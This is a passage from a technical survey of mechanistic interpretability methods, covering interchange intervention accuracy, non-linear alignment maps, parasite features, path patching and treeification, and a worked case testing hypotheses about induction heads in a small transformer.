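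Drawing replacement values from a dataset gives an ambiguous intervention a definite result, but that result is an average. If a test picks people with medium cholesterol at random from this population, about 73% of them have high LDL and 27% have high HDL, and the average probability of heart disease in the first version is 61%. A dataset with a different mixture would give a different average, even though the causal relationships would be the same.

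### Interchange interventions

In a real network, a researcher can't try every value that a group of neurons might take, and usually has no formula for translating those values. An interchange intervention avoids both difficulties by taking the values from real inputs. The researcher applies resample ablation to one group of nodes in the network, makes the same swap in the simple model with the same reference and counterfactual inputs, and compares the outputs. (Most of this literature calls the two inputs the base and the source.) Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the outputs agree:

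$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr\left[\text{output of } L_i = \text{output of } H_{\omega(i)}\right]$$

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the output unchanged, whereas here the simple model often predicts a particular new output. For example, the network that compares pairs answers "same relation" on the reference input 0, 0, 1, 1. Replacing the first group's values with those from the input 1, 0, 1, 1 should change the answer to "different relation", and it does.

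Because the score is an average, it can hide a serious failure on a few swaps. Schooltink and Zennaro instead define the error of an abstraction by its worst case, meaning the largest discrepancy over all choices of which variables to set and which to observe. This worst-case error is a much stricter standard and is harder to estimate from a sample.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence about intermediate nodes than it seems. Suppose a network decides whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. It first computes $m$, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two bits is 1 and 0 otherwise, and then combines $m$ with the third bit. A researcher proposes a model that adds the first two bits, $S = x_1 + x_2$, and then checks whether $S + x_3$ is odd. If the counterfactual input begins with 1, 1, the swap sets $S$ to 2 and $m$ to 0. In both models the answer then depends only on the third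 bit of the reference input. The outputs agree after every possible swap, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though $m$ is 0 both when $S$ is 0 and when $S$ is 2.

Yet the network never computes the sum. Its node $m$ is 0 both for inputs that begin with 0, 0 and for inputs that begin with 1, 1, while $S$ is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. No function can map one value of $m$ to two values of $S$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues warn that when two inputs conflict in this way, the abstraction relation does not hold for the proposed alignment. The claim becomes correct if the researcher merges the values 0 and 2 of $S$ into "even", but the score does not show that this is necessary. The researcher has to compare the intermediate values themselves, for instance by checking whether $m$ determines $S$.

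### Counting the explanations that pass

The sum and its parity both score perfectly as explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations can pass in networks small enough for a near-exhaustive search. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

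They searched in two directions. In the first, they tested every subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they worked through the layers and listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that each neuron's activations could represent, given the gates already assigned to the neurons before it. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in total.

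The second search started from algorithms. Several algorithms for XOR combine an OR gate with an AND gate, for example, and the researchers found 56 formulas of the allowed depth. For two algorithms, they tried every assignment of neurons to the intermediate gates. Excluding assignments that merely restricted a larger one, 159 had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

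As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations from the first search rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of assignments from the second rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpretation from the first search. These counts are underestimates, because the researchers had to skip the larger subnetworks. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates.

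XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from noise, and many computations can agree on all four. To see whether the problem was confined to such tasks, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced those layers' behaviour on the training images. They also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. This is debatable, because a network with spare neurons may carry out the same computation twice, in which case both explanations describe computations it performs.

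An explanation may not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but finding out which algorithm the network uses requires stricter criteria. In these experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one candidate.

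### When the map may be any function

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in groups of whole neurons. In trained networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons that also carry other information, so researchers often change coordinates first. An invertible map $\varphi$ turns the activation vector $h$ into a new vector of the same length. The researcher swaps some of the new coordinates, here called $C$, keeps the others, $\bar{C}$, and then converts the result back:

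$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\left(\varphi(h_c)_C,\; \varphi(h_r)_{\bar{C}}\right)$$

Here $h_r$ and $h_c$ are the activations on the reference and counterfactual inputs. If $\varphi$ is a rotation, this is the same as splitting the activation into a subspace and a remainder. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to learn a rotation that makes the network's outputs after the swaps match the simple model's. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained to compare pairs, a search over whole neurons found no abstraction, but a rotation was enough to reveal the expected algorithm.

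*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\varphi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction, under interchange interventions, of every network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.

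No two inputs share an activation vector, so the vector identifies the input, and $\varphi$ can assign to it whatever value the algorithm's variable has on that input. Because every output is reachable, $\varphi^{-1}$ can send each swapped combination to some vector that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a lookup table can reproduce any function.

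The experiments show that a learned map can do this in practice. The first ones used a three-layer network trained to compare pairs. With rotations, accuracy for the expected algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer. Earlier work had treated patterns like this as evidence of where the network represents the variables. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. Even on untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy.

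The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, by naming the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a non-linear map gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models of every size when their weights were random. A perfect score from such a map is therefore no evidence that training has produced the algorithm.

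### The case for restricting the map

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a researcher still has to find it from a limited number of examples. In the pair-comparison task, accuracy for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that even their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm. More importantly, when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low because the map had learned something about the particular names.

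Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on generalisation. They accept that even an irregular map shows, in a minimal sense, that a network implements an algorithm, because a researcher can use the map to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But people usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than explain a fixed list of behaviours. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the child should also manage with pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An explanation that depends on a map fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

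Geiger, Harding and Icard also show how strange an interpretation can become without any restriction. A circuit might compute whether the first pair matches, and separately compute the final answer directly from all four inputs. It has no node for whether the second pair matches, but an invertible map can create one, because the final answer and the first judgement together determine the second. However, to set the first judgement to "no match" in the translated model, a researcher must fix one node of the circuit and also replace the function that computes the final answer. Many people would deny that this circuit works by comparing two judgements. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition concerns what makes a good explanation, and they leave their minimal definition of implementation unchanged.

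This gives a practical reason to prefer linear maps. The later parts of a network can easily read a variable that is available in linear form, so a linear map is more likely to find something the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency. The Pythia results also support this preference. For the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

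Restricting the search to linear maps can lead a researcher to conclude that a variable is absent when the network stores it in non-linear form. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector encodes a symbol and its magnitude encodes the symbol's position. Sutter, Minder and colleagues advise using linear maps when there are independent reasons to expect linear representations, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights as a control, since a map that succeeds there will probably succeed on any network.

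Even linear maps can connect variables that are separate in the network. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular (say, −0.5) or plural (+0.5). "The man" gives the vector (−1, −0.5), and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5).

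Now suppose the learned map selects the diagonal between the two directions. The first vector's component along the diagonal is (−0.75, −0.75), which leaves a remainder of (−0.25, 0.25). The second vector's component is (0.25, 0.25). Replacing the first vector's component with the second's gives (0, 0.5), and the model continues "the man" with a plural verb. The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number, although in ordinary use gender never affects it.

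Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found such features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. An earlier dispute about similar cases concerned the purpose of the explanation. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of distributed alignment search replied that its explanations still allow a researcher to predict and manipulate the model. That defence is adequate for a researcher who only wants to change the verb, but it doesn't address how the model normally chooses it.

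## Giving each path its own input

Merging nodes makes a graph coarser, whereas treeification makes it finer by giving every path its own copy of the input. A researcher can then change what travels along one path without changing the others, even if they all run through the same components.

### Copying the shared nodes

The small residual network of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, $G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$ with $A(x) = f_0(x) + x$, has two shared nodes, $A$ and $x$. To treeify the graph, the researcher first copies $A$ and everything upstream of it, so that $f_1$ takes one copy as input and the final addition takes the other. Each copy of $A$ has its own $f_0$ and $x$, but that $x$ still feeds both $f_0$ and $A$. Copying each $x$ as well gives a graph with four input nodes and no shared nodes. Starting with $x$ gives the same result.

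In algebra, this means writing the network out in full and giving each occurrence of $x$ its own label:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each argument is the start of one path. The path from $x_3$ goes through both layers, the one from $x_2$ only through $f_1$, the one from $x_1$ only through $f_0$, and the one from $x_0$ through neither. When all four arguments are equal, $G_T$ gives the same output as $G$. Path patching sets the arguments of the important paths to the reference input and the rest to the counterfactual input.

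Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(x) = x^2$, with reference input 1 and counterfactual input 3. The original output is $(2 + 1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$. To test the claim that the node $f_0$ is unimportant, the researcher replaces its value with $f_0(3) = 6$ everywhere, and the output becomes $(6 + 1)^2 + 6 + 1 = 56$. A narrower claim is that $f_1$ doesn't use what $f_0$ computes. To test it, the researcher changes only $x_3$, the input to the path that runs through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, and the output becomes $(6 + 1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 52$. Both claims are false here, because the output changes by 44 in the first test and by 40 in the second.

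Setting each of the four arguments to 1 or 3 gives 16 combinations, each with a different output. Hypotheses about whole nodes can produce only five of these outputs: 12, 56, 84, 88 and 90.

### Effects that travel along chosen paths

The idea of changing a path rather than a node comes from causal inference. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001), considers a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work without this side effect, which means switching off the path from the drug to the headache. Setting "headache" to zero for everybody would answer a different question, because it would also remove headaches that have other causes.

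Pearl defines a path-specific effect for such cases. The cause $X$ changes from a reference value $x^*$ to a new value $x$, but only the selected paths carry the change. Suppose $X$ feeds $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ feeds $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ feeds $Y$. The effect along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$ alone is

$$f_Y\big(f_Z(x^*),\; f_W(f_Z(x), x^*)\big) - Y_{x^*}$$

where $Y_{x^*}$ is the outcome when $X$ stays at $x^*$. $Z$ appears here with two values, the new one on its way to $W$ and the old one on its way to $Y$. No single setting of the node $Z$ can do this. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the altered output in path patching is exactly this kind of quantity, with Pearl's selected paths being the ones that the hypothesis calls unimportant. In the numerical example, the effect along the path through both layers is 52 − 12 = 40.

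In medicine, such an effect can be impossible to estimate, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a 2005 proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that the difficulty arises when one variable passes the cause's influence along both a selected and an unselected path, as $Z$ does. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) mentions that one might construct both responses for logic gates in a digital circuit. A researcher can do the same for a neural network by running it on both inputs and combining the stored values.

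Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also show that interventions on nodes are a special case of interventions on edges, which are in turn a special case of interventions on paths. In the small network, some path interventions cannot be expressed as edge interventions. For example, setting $x_3$ and $x_0$ to 3 gives $49 + 2 + 3 = 54$. Together, the two paths with these inputs use every edge in the graph, so no selection of edges picks out only this pair.

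The effects of individual paths do not generally sum to their combined effect. Changing $x_3$ alone raises the output by 40 and changing $x_2$ alone raises it by 16, but changing both raises it by 72, because $f_1$ squares their combined contribution. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Giving the drug while holding aspirin at its untreated level of zero has no effect, although the full treatment cures the patient. A path that seems unimportant when tested alone may therefore matter when another path changes too.

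In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) define path contributions that do sum to the total change in output. They multiply the derivatives along each path and integrate the product as the input moves in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value. When the input in the example moves from 1 to 3, the paths from $x_3$, $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_0$ contribute 48, 24, 4 and 2. These sum to 78, the difference between the outputs 90 and 12. The contribution of 48 is midway between 40, the effect of changing the path from $x_3$ first, and 56, the effect of changing it last. Because it is an average over contexts, it doesn't give the effect of any particular replacement.

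### Three inputs at one node

Copied paths can also combine more inputs than the original graph allows. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev's comparison of methods illustrates this with a four-node graph in which $A$ feeds $B$ and $C$, $B$ feeds $C$ and $D$, and $C$ feeds $D$. The three paths from $A$ to $D$ are $A \to B \to D$, $A \to C \to D$ and $A \to B \to C \to D$.

$D$ depends directly on only $B$ and $C$. If the researcher replaces $B$ with its value on another input, $C$ depends on both the reference input and that other input, and $D$ receives information from only those two. If the researcher replaces both $B$ and $C$, using two other inputs, the reference input no longer affects $D$. In either case, at most two inputs affect the output.

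After treeification, $D$ reads one copy of $B$, and $C$ reads another. For a numerical version, let $B = 2A$, $C = A + B$ and $D = B + C$. Then

$$D = 2a_1 + (a_2 + 2a_3)$$

With $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 10$ and $a_3 = 100$, the output is $2 + 10 + 200 = 212$. No combination of the original nodes' values on these three inputs can produce 212.

The researcher can get this number without building the larger graph. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe path patching as a recursive interchange intervention, in which a replacement value comes from a run that already contains a replacement. The researcher first runs the network on 10 with $B$ set to its value on the input 100, which gives $C = 10 + 200 = 210$. The researcher then sets $C$ to 210 in a run on 1, where $B$ is 2, and the output is again 212.

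### The starting graph decides which paths exist

Treeification copies the paths that are already in the graph and cannot add new ones. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the distributive law to show how much this matters. The expressions $x(y + z)$ and $xy + xz$ are always equal, so no choice of inputs can distinguish them. With $x = 2$, $y = 3$ and $z = 4$, both give 14. But in the graph for $x(y + z)$, $x has one outgoing edge, and changing the value on that edge to 5 gives 35. In the graph for $xy + xz$, $x$ has two outgoing edges, and changing the value to 5 only on the edge that leads to $xy$ gives $15 + 8 = 23$. A researcher who wants to claim that $x$ matters only through its product with $z$ has to start from the graph for $xy + xz$.

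In a residual network, each module doubles the number of paths, since a path can go through the module or around it. Dividing a module into smaller units adds more paths. If $f_0$ in the two-layer network is the sum of two heads, the four paths become six, and the number of possible sets of important paths rises from 16 to 64. The path through $f_0$ into $f_1$ becomes two paths, one for each head, and the researcher can call one important and the other not.

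For GPT-2 small, the numbers quickly become enormous:

| Nodes in the graph | Factor per layer | Paths from input to output |
|---|---|---|
| One per attention layer and MLP | 4 | About 17 million |
| One per head and MLP | 26 | About $10^{17}$ |
| As above, with separate query, key and value inputs | 74 | About $3 \times 10^{22}$ |

These counts treat all token positions together, so a graph with a node for each position would have many more.

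How much a finer graph adds also depends on how its author draws the edges. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies a transformer with two attention layers and two MLPs. A graph with one edge from each earlier output to each later module has 15 edges. Making the query and key computations separate nodes raises the count to 23. The second attention layer reads three terms. Once its attention weights are fixed, it transforms each term separately, so the finer graph gives the layer three outputs instead of one. A researcher can then make a claim about one term's path through the layer.

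### What the copies cost

The number of paths can grow exponentially with depth, so the compute needed to evaluate the treeified graph can too. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev note that computing a single causal scrubbing output can take time exponential in the size of the explanation, while an interchange intervention on the original graph takes linear time.

Much of the work is repetition, however. If only the path from $x$ through $A$ to $f_1$ is important, the test on the small network computes

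$$f_1(f_0(x_c) + x_r) + f_0(x_c) + x_c$$

and $f_0(x_c)$ appears twice. Because path patching uses one counterfactual input throughout, the software can calculate this term once and store it. With a different input for each path, it would have to calculate both.

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, following only the branches that are important under the hypothesis, so it never builds the whole tree. When it reaches an unimportant node, it takes that node's value from an ordinary run on a random input and stops there. The amount of computation therefore depends on how detailed the hypothesis is rather than on the number of paths in the network. Testing Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis checker combines up to 51 inputs, of which 42 feed a single head, one for each position in the string. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev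 suggest following only a small random part of the tree, but they don't know whether the test would remain as strict.

A researcher interested in one path can avoid the rest of the tree. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, pass a change along the path from node to node. In the numerical example, changing the input of $f_0$ from 1 to 3 changes its output by 4. The input to $f_1$ then rises from 3 to 7, so its output rises by 40. Adding this to the original 12 gives 52, as before.

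Finding the important paths is harder than testing one. Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the output and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must name the recipient of a gift, their circuits contained 97.5% of the nodes in a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, but only 47.6% of its edges. They also entered a benchmark that measures the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's. On the same task, the distance was 0.02 for GPT-2 small, level with the best method, but 0.57 for the deeper Qwen-2.5, where the best method scored 0.01. They suspect that their search found too few edges in Qwen-2.5. The benchmark tests their paths only indirectly, because it accepts only edge scores, which they calculated by adding up the scores of all the paths through each edge.

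The search assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when two extensions of a partial path have large effects in opposite directions, which cancel and make the partial path look negligible. Liu and colleagues found similar cancellation in a small network trained to read handwritten digits. One neuron was highly active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the answer "3", because strong positive and negative effects cancelled among its 16,384 outgoing paths.

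Their own search avoids the assumption by calculating an upper limit on the contribution of any path in a group that shares the same beginning. It always explores the group with the highest limit next, and it accepts a complete path only when its contribution is at least as large as every remaining limit. On a laptop, it found the strongest of about $10^{28}$ paths in a 12-layer MLP, in time roughly proportional to the number of paths requested. They tested it on image classifiers and a model of the retina, and a language model's attention layers would be a harder case. For now, the computation required remains a practical obstacle. *APP* (2025) calls path patching one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits and tries to speed it up by pruning the network for the task at hand.

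### Hypotheses on which the methods disagree

Treeification is one of several differences between causal scrubbing and its alternatives. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev compare causal scrubbing with interchange interventions and locally consistent abstractions, and use three small cases to show that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects. The last method learns a map that translates each node's values into values in the simple model, then checks the causal abstraction condition one step at a time. For each node, computing its value and then translating it must give the same result as translating its inputs and then computing the value in the simple model. The other two methods check only the final output.

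In the first example, a network computes $u = x^2$ and $v = x^2$ and outputs their average. The hypothesis is that the output equals $u$, and it leaves out $v$. On the input 1, replacing $v$ with its value on the input 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, so causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis. An interchange intervention that replaces $u$ in the same way also gives 5, but the hypothesis predicts 9. In ordinary runs, $u$ and $v$ are always equal, so the hypothesis is correct at every step and a local check on those runs accepts it.

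The second network reads two bits, stores the first in $p$, and always outputs 0. Under the hypothesis, $p$ records whether both bits are 1, which the network never computes. Changing $p$ cannot change the output, so both output-based methods accept the hypothesis. The local check rejects it because $p$ is 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and no map can translate that value into both "no" and "yes".

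In the third, $u$ holds the first of two numbers, $v$ holds the second, and the network adds them. The hypothesis is that each node holds the entire input and that the output is the sum of the two numbers in $u$. No other input agrees with the reference input on everything a node supposedly holds, so causal scrubbing replaces nothing and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention that takes the value of $u$ from a run on 5, 7 and inserts it into a run on 1, 2 gives $5 + 2 = 7$, while the simple model predicts 12. The claim also fails the local check, because $u$ does not determine the second number.

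| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions one of two identical copies | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Adds a step that the output ignores | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Says every node holds the whole input | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The methods can also give different measures of how wrong an explanation is. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation describes the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. The local error at each step is small, but over a long simulation the differences grow until the two outputs are unrelated. A method that compares only outputs would then score the explanation as completely wrong.

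### Stricter, or only more expressive

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev regard treeification as the only way in which causal scrubbing is stricter than all the other methods, since it can test combinations of values that the others never generate. Nitishinskaya disagreed in a comment, saying that treeification makes hypotheses more expressive. For instance, a researcher can claim that a first-layer head matters only for one second-layer head, which cannot be expressed as a hypothesis about whole nodes.

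The four-node graph provides an example that supports the first view. Let $B$ copy $A$, let $C$ store both numbers it reads, and let $D$ output 1 if at least two of the three numbers it receives are equal, and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is that $B$ and $C$ carry no relevant information and the output is always 1. On the original graph, at least two of the numbers stay equal whichever nodes the researcher replaces, so interchange interventions give a perfect score. Causal scrubbing can give the three paths the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The output is then 0, and the hypothesis fails.

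The hypothesis fails because the copies receive independent inputs; copying alone would not make it fail. Path patching uses the same treeified graph but only one reference and one counterfactual input, so two of the three numbers must be equal and the hypothesis passes. Whether the extra strictness is desirable depends on the claim, because all three numbers are the same in an ordinary run. Redwood Research itself wants the inputs to a treeified model to keep some of their usual correlations, though it is not sure which ones matter.

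The two views are compatible. For a fixed hypothesis, independent inputs allow more replacements, which gives the hypothesis more ways to fail. But a researcher who doesn't want to claim that two copies of a node can vary independently can give them the same input. Doing this for all copies of every node makes the test the same as on the original graph. Redwood treats independent sampling as part of what a hypothesis asserts, so a hypothesis is more specific when it allows the test to draw more values separately.

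## A worked case: induction heads at finer and finer grain

A more specific hypothesis usually scores lower because it lets a test replace more of the network. Redwood Research saw this in 2022 when it tested the standard account of induction heads on a small language model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, revisited the question in 2023 using path patching. The two studies use most of the common rewrites and report a score at nearly every step.

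### The standard account

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. In Redwood's example, a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later breaks off at "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits the name into " D", "urs" and "ley", so the model should continue with "ley". At the second "urs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and copies it to the output.

To do this, the head has to find a position by the token that came before it, but the embedding of "ley" contains no information about its neighbours. In the standard account, which dates from 2021, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it, and so adds "the previous token was urs" to the residual stream at "ley". The induction head's query at the second "urs" then matches the key at "ley".

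In this account, the induction head's queries depend only on the embedding of the current token, its keys only on the previous-token head, and its values only on the embedding of the attended token. Barez and colleagues still describe the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model, but say the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

### Making the claims testable

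Redwood's model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 0.0 is the first head in the first layer. The researchers inspected the attention patterns and picked out head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads.

They measured the loss only on predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because counting what had followed them earlier in the same text predicted the next token better than fixed two-token statistics did. They did not check whether induction would help in any particular passage. For each example, they took all the replacement values from one other sequence.

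Separating the two induction heads from the other six in their layer made it possible to measure their contribution. Running only these two heads on the other sequence raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and all later scores are percentages of this 0.053 increase.

Redwood tested claims about what feeds these heads by separating their query, key and value inputs and splitting each into the token embeddings and the output of the first layer. The claim that values come only from the embeddings recovered 90%, while the same claim about queries recovered 51%.

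The claim about keys needed two more cuts. Separating head 0.0 from the other seven heads in its layer makes it possible to claim that only this head matters for the keys, but that leaves open whether it really works by looking at the previous token. So Redwood also split the head's output by token position. Leaving out layer normalisation, and writing $e_{t'}$ for the embedding at position $t'$, the test gives the key at position $t$ the input

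$$A_{t,t-1}(x_c)\,W_O W_V\, e_{t-1}(x_r) \;+ \sum_{t' \neq t-1} A_{t,t'}(x_c)\,W_O W_V\, e_{t'}(x_c)$$

Only the previous token comes from the reference input $x_r$. The attention weights also come from the other sequence, so the test also checks whether these weights can be treated as independent of the text. This claim recovered 79%.

Testing all three claims together recovered 35%. The loss was about 0.194, closer to the loss with the induction heads ablated than to the intact model's loss. Redwood asked some of the researchers who wrote an earlier paper on induction heads to guess the figure, and their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently knew that the account was a simplification.

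### Adding back what the account leaves out

Redwood then refined the hypothesis step by step:

| What the hypothesis allows | Values | Queries | Keys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention weights from the other sequence | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| The same, with three token positions for queries and keys | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
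| Four first-layer heads running normally | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Self-attending heads replaced by an approximation, for queries | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| The same, with a rule for the previous-token head's exceptions | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

Redwood improved the result to 62% by noticing that several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. Their outputs therefore contain a transformed copy of that token, which the induction heads may have learned to read alongside the embedding. With one node per head and position, Redwood could claim that all eight heads matter, but only through the current token for queries and values, and only through the previous token for keys.

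Redwood reached 76% by widening the window for queries and keys to the current token and the two before it. In the Dursley passage, " D" and "urs" have occurred together before, so checking for both gives a head better evidence that "ley" comes next. Three positions was the smallest window that captured nearly all of the effect.

Some of the remaining error came from the replaced attention weights. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to a lesser extent 0.1, often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At "Democratic", for instance, head 0.2 attended to every earlier "Democratic". Weights from another sequence put this attention in the wrong places, because that sequence's repeated words are elsewhere. When Redwood let these three heads and the previous-token head run normally for queries and keys, the score rose to 91%.

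The last major rewrite describes what the self-attending heads do. In this model, the values in the first layer depend on the token and not on its position, so every copy of "Democratic" has the same value $v$. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if it attends only to these copies, the weighted average is $v$, just as if it had attended only to the current token. Redwood therefore split each head's output into the output that this simpler attention pattern would give and an error, and took only the error from the other sequence. It used this rewrite for the queries and went back to the three-position window for the keys. The combined score was 86%.

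### Why Redwood preferred 86% to 91%

The hypothesis that scored 91% barely constrains four of the eight heads in the first layer. The test replaces nothing inside them when it computes the queries and keys, so their attention could depend on the text in any way. Under the 86% hypothesis, three of these heads act, for the queries, as if they attended only to the current token, and the previous-token head contributes through a narrow window with weights unrelated to the text. Redwood calls a hypothesis more specific when it includes more claims about the mechanism and permits more extreme interventions. It judged the extra claims to be worth a five-point lower score, a difference in loss of less than 0.003.

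The separate score for queries fell from 98% to 97% when the approximation replaced the self-attending heads. The score for keys fell from 97% to 91%, largely because the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the tokenizer turns the apostrophe into two fragments, and the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I".

Redwood wrote a short rule for such cases. A position counts as atypical if the previous token is "a", "an" or a fragment of certain quotation marks, or if the current token is "to" or a full stop. The test then takes the head's attention weights at each position from another sequence where that position has the same classification. This raised the key score to 94% and the total to 89%. The rule is crude, as Redwood acknowledges, because it treats different departures from the usual pattern as interchangeable. It also describes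 patterns in one small model, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for another.

There is no agreed way to weigh a hypothesis's specificity against its score. The claim that everything matters scores 100%, but the standard account, which scores 35%, is far more informative. The finer graph allowed Redwood to state claims between these extremes. Scores rose when a claim let through more of the relevant information, and the finer graph alone didn't raise them. The 91% result is better for someone who only wants a reduced model with nearly the original loss, but someone who wants to know what the heads do learns more from the hypothesis that scored 86%.

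### The path-patching rerun

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested similar hypotheses on a model with the same design and the same three heads in the same roles. The standard account explained 28.2% of the effect. When they allowed every first-layer head to pass on the current token to queries and values, and the previous token to keys, the figure rose to 48.6%. Most of the gain came from queries and values. The score for keys rose only from about 53% to 56%, which suggested that tokens before the previous one also mattered. Using a three-token window for queries and keys brought the total to 55.2%.

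To find what was still missing, they looked at the tokens on which the altered model did worst. Many were names such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. They proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which makes a token more likely simply because it has occurred before and is the kind of token that tends to recur. Parroting requires the head's keys to depend on the attended token itself as well as on the tokens before it. Adding those paths gave 73.5%.

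Comparing this result with Redwood's earlier 89% doesn't show which graph was better, because the two studies used different metrics. The 2022 study measured loss recovered after selected tokens. The 2023 study measured the proportion explained over all tokens, using the absolute change in loss on each one. For example, one article mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and later follows "Newport" with "Jazz". The original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. The altered model is worse at induction, so it does better here. This improvement raises the loss recovered but lowers the proportion explained, which treats any change in loss as an error.

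The scores for keys show how much these choices matter. In 2022, the standard claim about keys restricted head 0.0 to the previous token and replaced its attention weights. The corresponding claim in 2023 was less strict because it let the head use any earlier token, yet it scored about 53%, compared with 79% in 2022. The difference in strictness can't explain the lower score. Redwood had also noted in 2022 that its scores fell when it included all tokens.

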